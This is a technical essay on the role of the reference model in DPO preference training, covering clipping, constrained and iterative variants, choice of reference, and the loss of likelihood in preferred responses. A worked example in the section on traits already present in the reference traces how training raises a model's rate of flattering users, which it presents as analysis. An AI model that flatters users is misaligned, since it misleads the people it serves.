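| Full HyPO recipe | 34.7% | 33.6% | not reported |

The headline results come from the full recipe in the last row, which also uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and requires an extra margin of 10 on every pair. Averaged over both win rates for the base and the instruction-tuned Llama-3 models, it beats DPO by 8.9 points. Without these two additions, the lead falls by 4.2 points to 4.7, which is the gain from clipping alone. Added to clipping separately, the better reference contributes about 2.7 points and the extra margin only 0.1. The ablation has no run that combines the better reference with unclipped DPO, so it doesn't show whether clipping still helps once the reference is good.

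It is also unclear whether premature satisfaction explains the gain. The controlled comparison used β = 0.01, where the damping is mild. On a pair with a reference margin of −47, clipping raises the weight from 0.50 to 0.62 at the start of training and from 0.38 to 0.50 when the policy reaches even odds. Raising the weight by about a quarter on nearly half the dataset may well be enough to change the model, but it is a moderate reweighting, since the gradients on these pairs were far from vanishing even without clipping.

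Longer answers may also explain some of the gain in win rate. If the preferred response in a pessimistic pair is often the longer one, extra weight on these pairs should encourage longer answers. In the controlled comparison, the raw win rate rose by 6.6 points and the length-controlled win rate by 4.5. For the full recipe on Mistral-7B-Instruct, the gains over DPO were 16.5 points raw and 3.8 points length-controlled. Longer answers would produce this pattern, so the length-controlled figures are safer to rely on.

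### Is DPO equivalent to RLHF only with a good reference?

Pessimistic pairs are also the basis for Yang and colleagues' claim that DPO is only conditionally equivalent to RLHF.

1. RLHF's ideal policy ranks a pair correctly only if the reference margin is greater than minus the reward gap divided by β.
2. The DPO loss on a pair always falls when the policy margin rises, so DPO keeps pushing the margin up without limit.
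3. Where the condition in step 1 fails, RLHF settles on a policy that favours the rejected response while DPO pushes towards the preferred one, so the two methods have different objectives. Where the condition holds on every pair, their optima coincide.

Step 1 follows from the pair formula, and step 2 is correct for a pair with one fixed label. Step 3 is flawed because the two halves of its proof make different assumptions about the labels. The first half assumes that labels follow the true preference rates, and uses this to show that the optima coincide under a good reference. The second half argues that the optima differ under a bad reference, but it fixes the label on $y_w$ and relies on the DPO loss falling when the policy margin rises slightly above RLHF's optimum.

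Raising the policy margin above RLHF's optimum can lower the loss on any pair. Suppose raters prefer $y_w$ three to one, β = 1, and the policy margin rises by 1 from RLHF's optimum. The loss falls from 0.288 to 0.116 if every label favours $y_w$, but rises from 0.562 to 0.640 if the labels split three to one. These losses are the same whether the reference gives the two responses even odds or favours the rejected one nine to one, because the loss depends only on the relative margin. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss and RLHF have the same optimum on every pair when the labels match the true preference rates. When each pair has a single fixed label, the optima differ on every pair, however good the reference is.

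Yang and colleagues concede in their appendix that the algebra of the DPO derivation holds whatever the sign of the ideal policy's margin. They still object that an RLHF developer can trace a bad outcome to the penalty or the reward model, whereas a DPO loss curve gives no sign of trouble. That is a fair practical warning, although plotting the policy margin alongside the loss would reveal the problem. The deeper disagreement is about the target, since RLHF's ideal policy also ranks the disputed pairs wrongly. Anyone who finds such rankings unacceptable needs a different objective for both methods.

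How often the ideal policy ranks pairs wrongly is uncertain. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, so the ideal policy ranks 54.5% correctly. Chen and colleagues calculated idealised medians that are mostly above 90%. The models, datasets and values of β differ, but the assumed strength of the preferences probably explains much of the gap. In Yang and colleagues' calculation, the reward shifts the margin by only 0.20 on average. At β = 0.1 this is a reward gap of 0.02, which means that raters favour the better response 50.5% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. Chen and colleagues replaced unanimous votes with a proportion just below one, and odds of 99:1 would already shift the margin by 46 at the same β.

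With three-to-one preferences, the shift would be 11. If the reference margins measured by Yang and colleagues followed a normal distribution, somewhat more than a third of the pairs would still violate the condition, so the problem would affect fewer than 45.5% of pairs but would not be rare.

### Constrained Preference Optimization

Yang and colleagues do propose a different objective. Their method is Constrained Preference Optimization (unrelated to Contrastive Preference Optimization, which has the same initials). It adds a bonus to the RLHF objective, equal to a coefficient γ times the average policy margin over the preference pairs. For a single pair, the new optimum satisfies

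$$\beta \times \text{relative margin} = \text{reward gap} + \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The last term depends on the unknown optimal policy, so the reference's probabilities replace that policy's. The loss is then the DPO loss with this fixed quantity subtracted inside the sigmoid, which keeps the gradient weight high until the policy has exceeded the extra margin. With γ large enough, the ideal policy favours the preferred response on every pair.

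The formula is awkward for long text. A response with a log-probability of −208 has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, so its inverse would be far larger than every other term and keep the weight at 1 throughout training. Training would then match the unweighted baseline that produced meaningless text for Rafailov and colleagues. A working implementation presumably rescales the probabilities. The substitution is also least accurate when the reference gives a response a very low probability. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but note that their guarantee about rankings doesn't depend on it.

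On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method achieved a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user queries, it scored 32.6% and DPO scored 28.9%, with only a small gap between the 90% confidence intervals.

The differences were much larger with a deliberately bad reference. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then used the result as both the reference and the starting point for training on the remaining pairs. DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, compared with 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for Constrained Preference Optimization. Under both methods, the share of pairs on which the policy had improved on the reference but still favoured the rejected response rose early in training. It then fell quickly under the constrained method,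 but many pairs remained in this group under DPO. This is good evidence that an extra margin helps a model recover from a bad start. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the reference alone, since the corruption also damaged the initial policy and left less data for preference training.

A second variant, Conservative Explicitly Constrained Preference Optimization, sets a minimum policy margin γ for each pair instead of adding a bonus. Yang and colleagues present it as theory and leave testing to later work. Without smoothing, its loss adds max(0, γ − reference margin) to the reference margin, which gives max(γ, reference margin). This is HyPO's clipped margin with a threshold of γ, and the smoothed losses are also identical. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues, who found little sensitivity to thresholds near zero, therefore also test this variant.

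Yang and colleagues also compared their main method, Constrained Preference Optimization, with a clipped reference. Under a newer judge than the one used for their main results, their method reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.0% and clipping reached 23.9%. The comparison favours their adaptive margin over clipping. It doesn't contradict the finding that clipping improves on DPO, because it includes no DPO score from the new judge.

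### When the label is wrong

Both remedies assume that the label is right and the reference wrong. If a rater misread the responses or clicked the wrong button, the damping limits how much the model learns from the mistake. Suppose a mislabelled pair has a reference margin of −20 at β = 0.1. When training has pushed the policy margin up to −10, DPO's weight on the pair is 0.27 and the clipped weight is 0.73. When the policy margin reaches 0, the weights are 0.12 and 0.50. Clipping pushes the policy towards the worse response about three to four times as hard as DPO does. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify label noise, though they don't test this. Yang and colleagues warn that stricter adherence to the data may amplify its biases, and suggest a smaller γ when developers are less confident in the labels.

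How much this protection helps depends on how well the reference ranks responses. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong and the reference agrees with the label on 55% of pairs, roughly the rate that Yuan and colleagues found for their best reference. If the two make mistakes independently, the reference ranks about 58% of pairs correctly, and wrong labels make up 26% of the pessimistic pairs and 15% of the others. A pair with a wrong label is therefore more likely to be damped than a pair with a correct one, but about three quarters of the damped pairs still have correct labels. If the reference ranked 80% of pairs correctly, half of the pessimistic pairs would have wrong labels.

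The size of the disagreement may also be informative. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs hardest for DPO to correct were much longer than the easy ones, and that the easy ones generally had less ambiguous labels. Some of the strongest damping may therefore fall on doubtful labels and some on long responses. Only the damping on doubtful labels is worth keeping, but a clip at zero removes both kinds. For a dataset with noisy labels, it seems sensible to check a sample of strongly pessimistic pairs by hand before deciding whether to clip.

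### Does ranking accuracy matter?

Ranking accuracy reflects how a model behaves in use, where no reference is present, less directly than Yuan and colleagues assume. A model in use generates text token by token and never chooses between two stored responses. It would be very unlikely to produce either of them word for word, and we learn little about the text it does produce from knowing which of the two tiny probabilities is larger. Chen and colleagues explicitly don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, because a model could become an excellent classifier of preference pairs without being able to write well.

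An experiment on Pythia 2.8B compared ranking accuracy with win rate, which GPT-4 judged on 500 responses to training prompts. Early in DPO training, the two rose together. Once the model's weights had moved far enough from the reference model's, ranking accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept improving, but the win rate fell.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference margin in the loss by a factor between 0, which removes the reference, and 2, which doubles its influence. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together when the reference had a strong influence, but stopped doing so in models that had moved far from it. Chen and colleagues suggest that increasing the margins too much damages the general writing ability that the model acquired in pretraining.

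This complicates the case for correcting every pessimistic pair. Correcting a ranking with a reference margin of −50 requires a large change in probabilities, and changes that large move the model into the region where better rankings no longer predict better text. In the controlled comparison by Yuan and colleagues, accuracy and win rate improved together, which suggests that a 4.5-point gain in accuracy was too small to reach that region. Their full method also beat DPO on the average of six general benchmarks for three of four starting models. However, it scored between 1 and 5 points below DPO on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, for three of the four.

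## Choosing, strengthening and updating the reference model

Clipping overrides the reference margin on selected pairs. Developers can also replace the reference model, because the DPO loss doesn't require it to be the model that training starts from. The loss uses only one number from the reference for each pair, its margin, which *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes as a constant offset for each example. Two references whose margins match on every training pair would produce identical training runs, even if they differed greatly in size or skill. β multiplies the offset, so the effect of a reference also depends on β.

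### How tightly to hold the policy

In 2024, Liu and colleagues varied both β and the reference model. They used DPO to train two models on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs. One was a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on chat data, and the other was Tülu 2 7B, which derives from Llama 2. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 7.57% and 8.50% before DPO, and the table gives the rates afterwards, in percent. "Own" means the reference was the model's own SFT version, and a dash means the researchers did not report that combination.

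| β | Mistral, own | Mistral, Mistral-Instruct-v0.2 | Mistral, Llama-3-70B | Tülu, own | Tülu, Mistral-Instruct-v0.2 | Tülu, Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | 18.74 | 13.29 | – | 7.61 | 9.79 |
| 1 | – | 20.25 | 9.59 | – | 7.85 | 11.17 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 19.58 | 10.99 | 9.38 | degenerate | 10.31 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | – | – | 9.96 | – | – |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | – | – | 10.46 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 17.18 | 15.37 | 7.86 | degenerate | 9.16 |
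| 0.005 | 12.36 | 15.34 | 11.70 | degenerate | degenerate | 3.29 |

With their own SFT versions as references, the models did best at β = 0.01 and 0.02, well below the 0.1 used to train Zephyr and Tülu 2. Performance falls sharply a little below the best value. Halving β from 0.01 to 0.005 lowered Mistral's score by nearly four points, and at 0.005 Tülu no longer produced usable text. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) found similarly low best values for newer models, between 0.005 and 0.05 for versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B.

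β changed the policy far more than the ranking of responses by the implicit reward. As β fell from 0.1 to 0.005, Mistral's ranking accuracy on validation pairs rose from 49.5% to 70.4%, while its reward accuracy only rose from 71.8% to 76.6%. Tülu's ranking accuracy rose from 46.2% to 68.0%, and its reward accuracy slipped from 77.3% to 75.0%. Mistral's best ranking accuracy came at 0.005, where its win rate was lower than at any other β tested with its own reference. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that better rankings stop predicting better text once the policy has moved far enough.

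The damage seems to start with a few tokens. The end-of-response token lost the most probability on average among the common tokens that Liu and colleagues examined, and it lost more as β fell. Models trained with a small β therefore tended to write longer answers. The KL penalty applies to whole responses, so the probabilities of individual tokens can still change drastically. For example, a token with a log-ratio of −10 has become about 22,000 times less likely.

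### Borrowing a stronger reference

The two borrowed references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (20.55% on the same benchmark) and Llama-3-70B-Instruct (34.40%), were much better than the models being trained. Mistral gained four points with Mistral-Instruct as its reference, reaching 20.25%, but it peaked at 15.37% with the stronger Llama model, below its result with its own reference. Tülu did better with Llama-3-70B, reaching 11.17%, than with Mistral-Instruct, where it peaked at 7.85%, less than it scored before DPO.

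Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the trained model, perhaps through a shared architecture or similar pretraining data. Both Mistral models share a base model, and Tülu and Llama-3-70B are both in the Llama family.

The loss explains part of the pattern. When the reference is a different model from the starting policy, relative margins generally don't start at zero. Suppose the untrained policy has a margin of 2 on two pairs, and the reference has a margin of 12 on one and −8 on the other. At β = 1, the starting weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005, so the reference almost entirely determines which pairs the policy learns from. At β = 0.01, they are 0.525 and 0.475, so the choice of reference hardly matters.

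The results for Mistral fit this account. At β = 0.01, its three references gave win rates between 15.37% and 17.18%, but at β = 0.1 they ranged from 10.99% to 19.58%. With Llama-3-70B as the reference, Mistral did best at a β where the reference had little influence. Tülu with Mistral-Instruct as the reference doesn't fit as well, since it degenerated even at β = 0.01, where training with its own reference still gave a win rate of 7.86%.

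Compatibility is a reasonable guess with little evidence behind it. It rests on four pairings, which the researchers labelled after seeing the results, and they report no repeated runs. Tülu scores only 0.71 points higher with Llama-3-70B as its reference than with its own reference. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports standard deviations of about 0.8 points for most of its scores on the same benchmark, so only the Mistral pairing shows a clear improvement. Tülu and Llama-3-70B also have different tokenizers, so they are less alike than the family name implies. DPO still works despite the mismatch, because either tokenizer yields a log-probability for the whole response.

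Since only the margins reach the loss, any incompatibility must show up in them, which suggests some inexpensive tests:

- Shuffle the Llama-3-70B margins among the pairs before training Mistral. This preserves their spread but destroys the information about individual pairs. If the harm remains, large offsets are the likely cause, whatever the reference's opinion of each pair.
- Rescale the margins of an unrelated reference to the spread of a related one. If compatibility is mainly a matter of scale, this should remove most of the difference.
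- Compare several references of equal strength from the same family and from other families, with repeated runs and a separate search for β each time.

Liu and colleagues propose KL divergence as a measure of similarity but note that it is hard to estimate reliably. The variance of the difference between the reference margin and the policy's starting margin would be easier to obtain, because DPO code already computes both margins.

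They also tried using the SFT model's probability of the response without the prompt as the reference, so the log-ratio measured how much the prompt raised that probability. Mistral reached 13.63% with this reference, compared with 16.25% with the usual one and slightly less with none. Conditioning the reference on the prompt therefore seems to help, at least for this model.

### Using a model trained on the same pairs

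Pan and colleagues obtain a stronger reference without using an external model. They first train the SFT model on the preference data with DPO or SimPO. They then go back to the original SFT model and train it with DPO on the same pairs, using the model from the first run as the reference. They call this reference the guide and the procedure Pre-DPO.

In Pre-DPO, a pair's starting weight is no longer always 0.5 but depends on what the first run achieved:

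$$\text{starting weight} = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\text{guide margin} - \text{SFT margin}]\big)$$

If the first run raised the margin on one pair by 20 and lowered it on another by 5, their weights at the start of the second run are 0.88 and 0.38 with β = 0.1. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model learned in the first. Clipping instead adds weight to pairs that the reference ranks wrongly, however hard they are. Pre-DPO's weighting is better if the difficult pairs are mostly mislabelled, but if their labels are right, it gives too little weight to pairs that may matter.

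The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose in all eight comparisons.

| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO, guide from DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO, guide from SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base, after SFT | 10.5% | 12.5% | 13.1% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3% | 39.3% | 33.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base, after SFT | 24.8% | 27.4% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2% | 53.3% | 51.7% | 54.6% |

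The average gain was 2.5 points, and scores on Arena-Hard rose in seven of the eight cases. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, at least on the Llama models. Two epochs of ordinary DPO used as much computation as the whole Pre-DPO procedure, but gave 11.0% on the base model and 35.2% on the instruction-tuned one, compared with 12.5% and 39.3% for Pre-DPO.

Could Pre-DPO simply be a way of lowering β? In the ideal case, the first run adds the reward gap divided by its β to the SFT margin, and the second run does the same on top:

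$$\text{final margin} = \text{SFT margin} + \text{reward gap} \times \left(\frac{1}{\beta_1} + \frac{1}{\beta_2}\right)$$

A single DPO run could reach the same policy with a β of $1/(1/\beta_1 + 1/\beta_2)$. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the best values were 0.01 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, which combine to 0.0083. For the two base models, the combined values are 0.0045 and 0.0049, while ordinary DPO did best at 0.005. In these three settings, Pre-DPO's target policy is therefore almost the same as the DPO baseline's. This supports the view that Pre-DPO's advantage comes from the order and emphasis of training, although real runs may stop far from that target.

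The formula also explains why a preference-trained reference needs a larger β. The reference's margins already include most of the desired change, so training needs to add little more, and a large β keeps that addition small. Liu and colleagues found this when they used their best DPO-trained Mistral as the reference for a new run. The best β rose from 0.01 to 1.0, and the win rate rose slightly, from 16.24% to 16.75%.

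It is less certain whether the guide must be trained on the same pairs. Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback into random halves and trained Qwen2.5 3B on each, using guides trained on either half. On one half, ordinary DPO reached 11.6%, compared with 13.9% with a guide from the same half and 12.9% with a guide from the other. On the second half, the figures were 13.9%, 14.1% and 13.8%. The researchers conclude that guides work best on the data they were trained on. However, ordinary DPO differed by 2.3 points between the two random halves, more than the 1.0 and 0.3 points they attribute to the guide's training data.

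Pre-DPO also reports higher average weights at the end of training and presents them as a sign of better data use. This is weak evidence, because a reference with larger margins automatically raises the weights.

### Moving the reference during training

Gorbatovski and colleagues update the reference within a single run. Their method, Trust-Region DPO, has a soft and a hard version. The soft update mixes the parameters of the two models after every training step:

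$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

The hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. Both the hard and soft updates shrink the relative margins back towards zero and return the weights towards 0.5.

The researchers wanted to stop DPO from moving probability to text outside the dataset. They suspect that once the probabilities of both responses start to fall, the loss flattens and the decline becomes hard to reverse, and that resetting the reference model restores the loss's curvature. They ran a small artificial problem 100 times. DPO did shift probability to sequences outside the data, and both methods of updating the reference model reduced the shift.

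On Llama-3-8B, they compared their method with DPO results from the SimPO paper, whose setup they had copied.

| Model and benchmark | DPO | Soft update | Hard update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Base, Arena-Hard | 15.9% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Instruct, Arena-Hard | 32.6% | 34.7% | 32.4% |

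Yuan and colleagues have since also found gains. The length-controlled win rate rose from 24.3% to 31.8% on Llama-3-8B-Base and from 40.9% to 46.7% on the instruction-tuned version. The gains on Mistral 7B were smaller, at 2.3 points for the base model and 1.4 for the instruction-tuned one. Their DPO baseline for Llama-3-8B-Base is six points higher than the one Gorbatovski and colleagues used, so it is much safer to compare results within one study than across studies.

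Results on Pythia models were mixed. A GPT-4 judge compared Trust-Region DPO with DPO on dialogue and summarisation, using three model sizes and both updates. Trust-Region DPO won more often than it lost in eight of the twelve comparisons, including all four with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, on which the researchers had explored the update settings. The policies in these comparisons, on both Pythia and the newer models, had at most 12 billion parameters.

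With the soft update, if the policy moves steadily, the reference trails it by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ of one step's movement. That is two thirds of a step at α = 0.6, the value used for Pythia, and a quarter of a step at α = 0.8, the value used for Llama. The relative margins therefore stay near zero, and every pair keeps a weight near 0.5. Pan and colleagues also warn that frequent updates make the weights more uniform and weaken the constraint.

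The soft update is in effect close to the unweighted baseline that produced meaningless text for Rafailov and colleagues, and it isn't clear why it works so much better. The policy may now stay near its starting point mainly because runs are short and learning rates are low.

### What a moving reference does to the reward

Call the original model $\pi_0$ and the policy after round $k$ $\pi_k$, and let each round use the previous policy as its reference. The implicit rewards of all the rounds then add up as follows:

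$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta \log \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_{k-1}(y \mid x)} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_K(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Every intermediate policy appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels and the sum telescopes. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), a paper on models that handle both images and text, derives a cumulative-reward property for its moving reference. The total still measures the whole distance from the original model, but each round's loss contains only that round's term. If a response gained probability in the first four rounds and its probability did not change in the fifth, its implicit reward against the latest reference is zero.

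The tie to the original model therefore loosens. Take the earlier example in which raters prefer w to l three to one, the original model's odds are 1:9 and β = 1. With a fixed reference, the ideal policy has odds of 1:3 however long training lasts. With a moving reference, each round triples the odds, so they go from 1:9 to 1:3, 1:1, 3:1 and 9:1. If every round recovers the same reward r, the general result is

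$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Ideally, $K$ rounds at β thus have the same effect as one round at β/K. In the first section's three-response example, response C has the highest reward and starts with a probability of 10%. At β = 1, one round raises it to 34%, two rounds to 66% and five rounds to 98%. With further rounds, the policy keeps moving toward always producing the best-rewarded response, because the penalty now limits only how far it moves in each round.

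Updating the reference during training also reduces premature satisfaction, in which a pair's weight falls while the policy still prefers the rejected response. Suppose the original reference margin on a pair is −10, training has raised the policy margin to −4, and β = 0.1. The weight has dropped to 0.35, and resetting the reference margin to −4 restores it to 0.5. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* gives a similar reason for updating the reference between training stages when later stages introduce preferred responses to which the original model assigns almost no probability.

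Moving the reference seems to have benefits that lowering β with a fixed reference does not. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with fixed and moving references at several values of β and measured each policy's KL divergence from the SFT model. GPT-4 then graded responses to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. Fixed and moving references gave similar grades near the SFT model. Further away, grades fell sooner with a fixed reference, and moving references reached a higher peak. Response quality therefore seems to depend on whether the reference moved during training as well as on the policy's final distance from the SFT model, though this rests on one small model and one automated judge.

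### New pairs in every round

In iterative DPO, developers collect new responses after each round, label them and train again. They can keep the original model as the reference or replace it with the latest policy. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) compared the two options on mathematical problems and found that updating the reference performed much better. According to the paper, updating in effect maximises the reward without the KL penalty, which is consistent with the formula above. However, the solutions quickly became less diverse. Mathematics is probably a favourable case for updating, because answers can be right or wrong and the labels can stay reliable even when the policy moves far from the original model.

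With less meaningful labels, the same accumulation can amplify a quirk. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) studied whether repeated training strengthens personality traits in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, such as misanthropy or a belief in being lucky. The rejected responses came from the initial model in every cycle. Traits grew stronger when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model, but not when each cycle restarted from the initial one. Each cycle's starting model was also its reference, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Still, the result is what we would expect from the telescoping sum, because restarting prevents the changes from adding up.

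Updating the reference can also let mistakes accumulate. Suppose wrong labels in the first round push the policy margin on a pair from 0 to −6, and the second round uses the correct label. With the original model as the reference and β = 0.1, the pair starts the second round with a weight of 0.65, because the policy's margin is below the reference's. With an updated reference, the change in margin is measured from −6, so the weight is 0.5. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), which proposes merging models during iterative DPO, warns that updates may continue in a biased direction once the reference is no longer a reliable anchor.

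Developers could also use a weighted average of the original model's margin and the latest policy's margin as the reference. If the original model has weight λ, the ideal margin settles at the original margin plus the reward gap divided by λβ, instead of growing without limit. With equal weights, the policy in the 1:9 example would approach odds of 1:1. A small λ would let the policy move further than a fixed reference would.

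## How the reference model's own training data enters the score

A log-ratio scores a response by how much more probable it is under the policy than under the reference. Anything the reference learned from pretraining text or fine-tuning examples cancels out of the score if the policy keeps it. The developer's choice of reference therefore determines which part of the model's training history counts toward the reward.

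### Traits that the reference already has

Suppose a pretrained base model flatters the user in 10% of its answers to a prompt. SFT on example conversations raises the share to 40%, and preference training raises it to 50%. The table shows the finished model's score against the base model and against the SFT model, treating all flattering answers as one outcome and all others as another.

| Reference | Flattering share under the reference | Log-ratio, flattering | Log-ratio, other | Gap |
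|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 40% | 0.22 | −0.18 | 0.41 |
| Base model | 10% | 1.61 | −0.59 | 2.20 |

The trained model's probability of flattery is only a quarter higher than the SFT model's, so flattery looks negligible when the SFT model is the reference. But that probability is five times the base model's. The two log-ratios differ by 1.39, the logarithm of the fourfold increase during SFT, as the reference-swap formula predicts.

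Which score is more useful depends on the question. If raters chose the flattering answer 60% of the time and β = 1, the gap of 0.41 recovers their preference exactly. The gap of 2.20 would imply that they chose it 90% of the time, which wrongly attributes the effect of the SFT examples to the raters. But the first score would badly mislead someone who wants to know how post-training as a whole changed the model, since half of the answers are now flattering and most of the increase happened before preference training began.

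The SFT data still shapes the finished policy, even though the score leaves it out. If the base model were the reference, the same 60% preference at β = 1 would, with ideal optimization, give a policy that flatters 14% of the time instead of 50%.

An outcome's log-ratio also can't exceed minus the logarithm of the reference's probability, because no policy can give the outcome a probability above 1. This maximum is 0.92 for flattery under the SFT model, but only 0.02 for a habit that the reference shows in 98% of its answers, such as refusing a dangerous request. If the policy showed that habit in only 50% of its answers, the log-ratio would be −0.67. A policy can therefore lose a lot of reward by weakening a habit that SFT has taught thoroughly, but gain almost none by strengthening it.

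### The average score of the reference's own answers

The average log-ratio over the reference's own responses, which came up earlier as a misleading sign of progress, is never positive. Writing it out shows why:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

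The first step inverts the fraction, which changes the sign of its logarithm. The resulting sum is by definition a KL divergence with the reference as its first argument. The average can't exceed zero because $\log z \le z - 1$ for any positive $z$. Applying this bound to each logarithm shows that the average is at most $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is 0 because both sums are 1.

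With the SFT model as the reference, the average in the example is 0.4 × 0.223 + 0.6 × (−0.182) = −0.020. If preference training had cut flattery to 30% instead, the average would have been −0.023. The average falls whichever way the policy moves, so it measures distance from the reference, not improvement.

Moving a trained model away from a fitted distribution also lowers likelihood, even when the movement follows no preference. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, fine-tuned two 7–8-billion-parameter models on answers that people had written and voted on at Reddit and StackExchange. The control gave every answer to a question equal weight. Giving extra weight to popular answers made unseen human answers less likely than under the control, and so did giving it to unpopular ones. Likelihood also fell in all forty further runs, which shuffled the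 weights at random. These runs used weighted fine-tuning, not DPO.

### Why preferred responses lose probability

During DPO training, the preferred responses often become less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report a fall in the probability of both the preferred and rejected responses. The loss permits this because, for a given reference model, it depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) plots the loss for a reference that gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. A policy with 0.8 and 0.04 has the same loss as a policy with 0.2 and 0.01, since the ratio is 20 in both, but the second policy leaves 79% of the probability for all other text, compared with 16% for the first.

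Rafailov and colleagues (2024) use the KL identity to explain why the preferred responses become less likely when developers have already fine-tuned the reference model on them. If the reference fits these responses perfectly, maximum likelihood training has made them as likely as it can, so any further change must make them less likely on average.

Real preferred responses are not exact samples from the reference, so the argument needs a correction. Let $p_w$ be the distribution that they come from. Then

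$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_w \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_w \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The first term on the right is the reference's misfit to the preferred responses, and the second is the policy's. Preferred responses gain probability on average only if the policy fits them better than the reference did. This average gain cannot exceed the reference's misfit, so no gain is possible if the reference already fits them perfectly.

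In the original DPO recipe, the reference model generates both responses in each pair, and the misfit is small but nonzero. Suppose the SFT model from the example generates the pairs, and raters choose a flattering answer over a plain one 60% of the time. Flattering answers then make up 44.8% of the preferred responses and 35.2% of the rejected ones. As the policy becomes more flattering, the average log-ratios change as follows.

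| Flattering share under the policy | Preferred responses | Rejected responses | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 44.8% | +0.005 | −0.014 | −0.005 |
| 50% (ideal at β = 1) | −0.001 | −0.040 | −0.020 |
| 60% (ideal at β = 0.5) | −0.042 | −0.120 | −0.081 |

The preferred responses gain a little probability until the policy flatters as often as they do. After that they lose probability, even though the gap between them and the rejected responses keeps widening. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a DPO run in which the log-probability of a preferred response followed this pattern, rising slowly and then declining, while that of the rejected response fell throughout. The paper attributes this to the initial probabilities and to how the responses relate to each other inside the network, so overshooting the preferred responses' rate of flattery may be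 only part of the cause.

According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises a response's likelihood if the response wins its comparisons more often than the current policy implies. At the start of training, the policy implies a 50% win rate for every response. Against a random opponent from the SFT model, a flattering answer wins 56% of the time and a plain one 46%. Plain answers therefore lose probability, even those that raters preferred, which make up more than half of all preferred responses.

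The possible gain is generally small. When the reference model writes both responses, the probability that a given response appears as the preferred one is at most twice its reference probability, so the misfit is at most log 2, or 0.69. At β = 0.1, a 73% preference requires a relative margin of 10. On new pairs from the same source, making preferred responses more likely can contribute at most 0.69 to an average margin of 10. The rest must come from making rejected responses less likely. A network that memorises its training pairs can exceed this limit on those pairs.

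None of this fully explains the falls in likelihood that researchers observe. Yuan, Lin and colleagues also ran DPO on pairs of human answers, starting from either an ordinary instruction-tuned model or the same model after SFT on the human answers, and used the starting model as the reference. The argument predicts that the likelihood of unseen human answers will fall when training starts from the model already fitted to human answers. Starting from the ordinary model left room for a rise, but the likelihood still fell in all four combinations of model and dataset. The measurement included unpopular answers as well as popular ones, so the preferred answers alone may have become more likely. Still, the result shows that a poorly fitting reference doesn't guarantee a gain in the likelihood of human answers overall.

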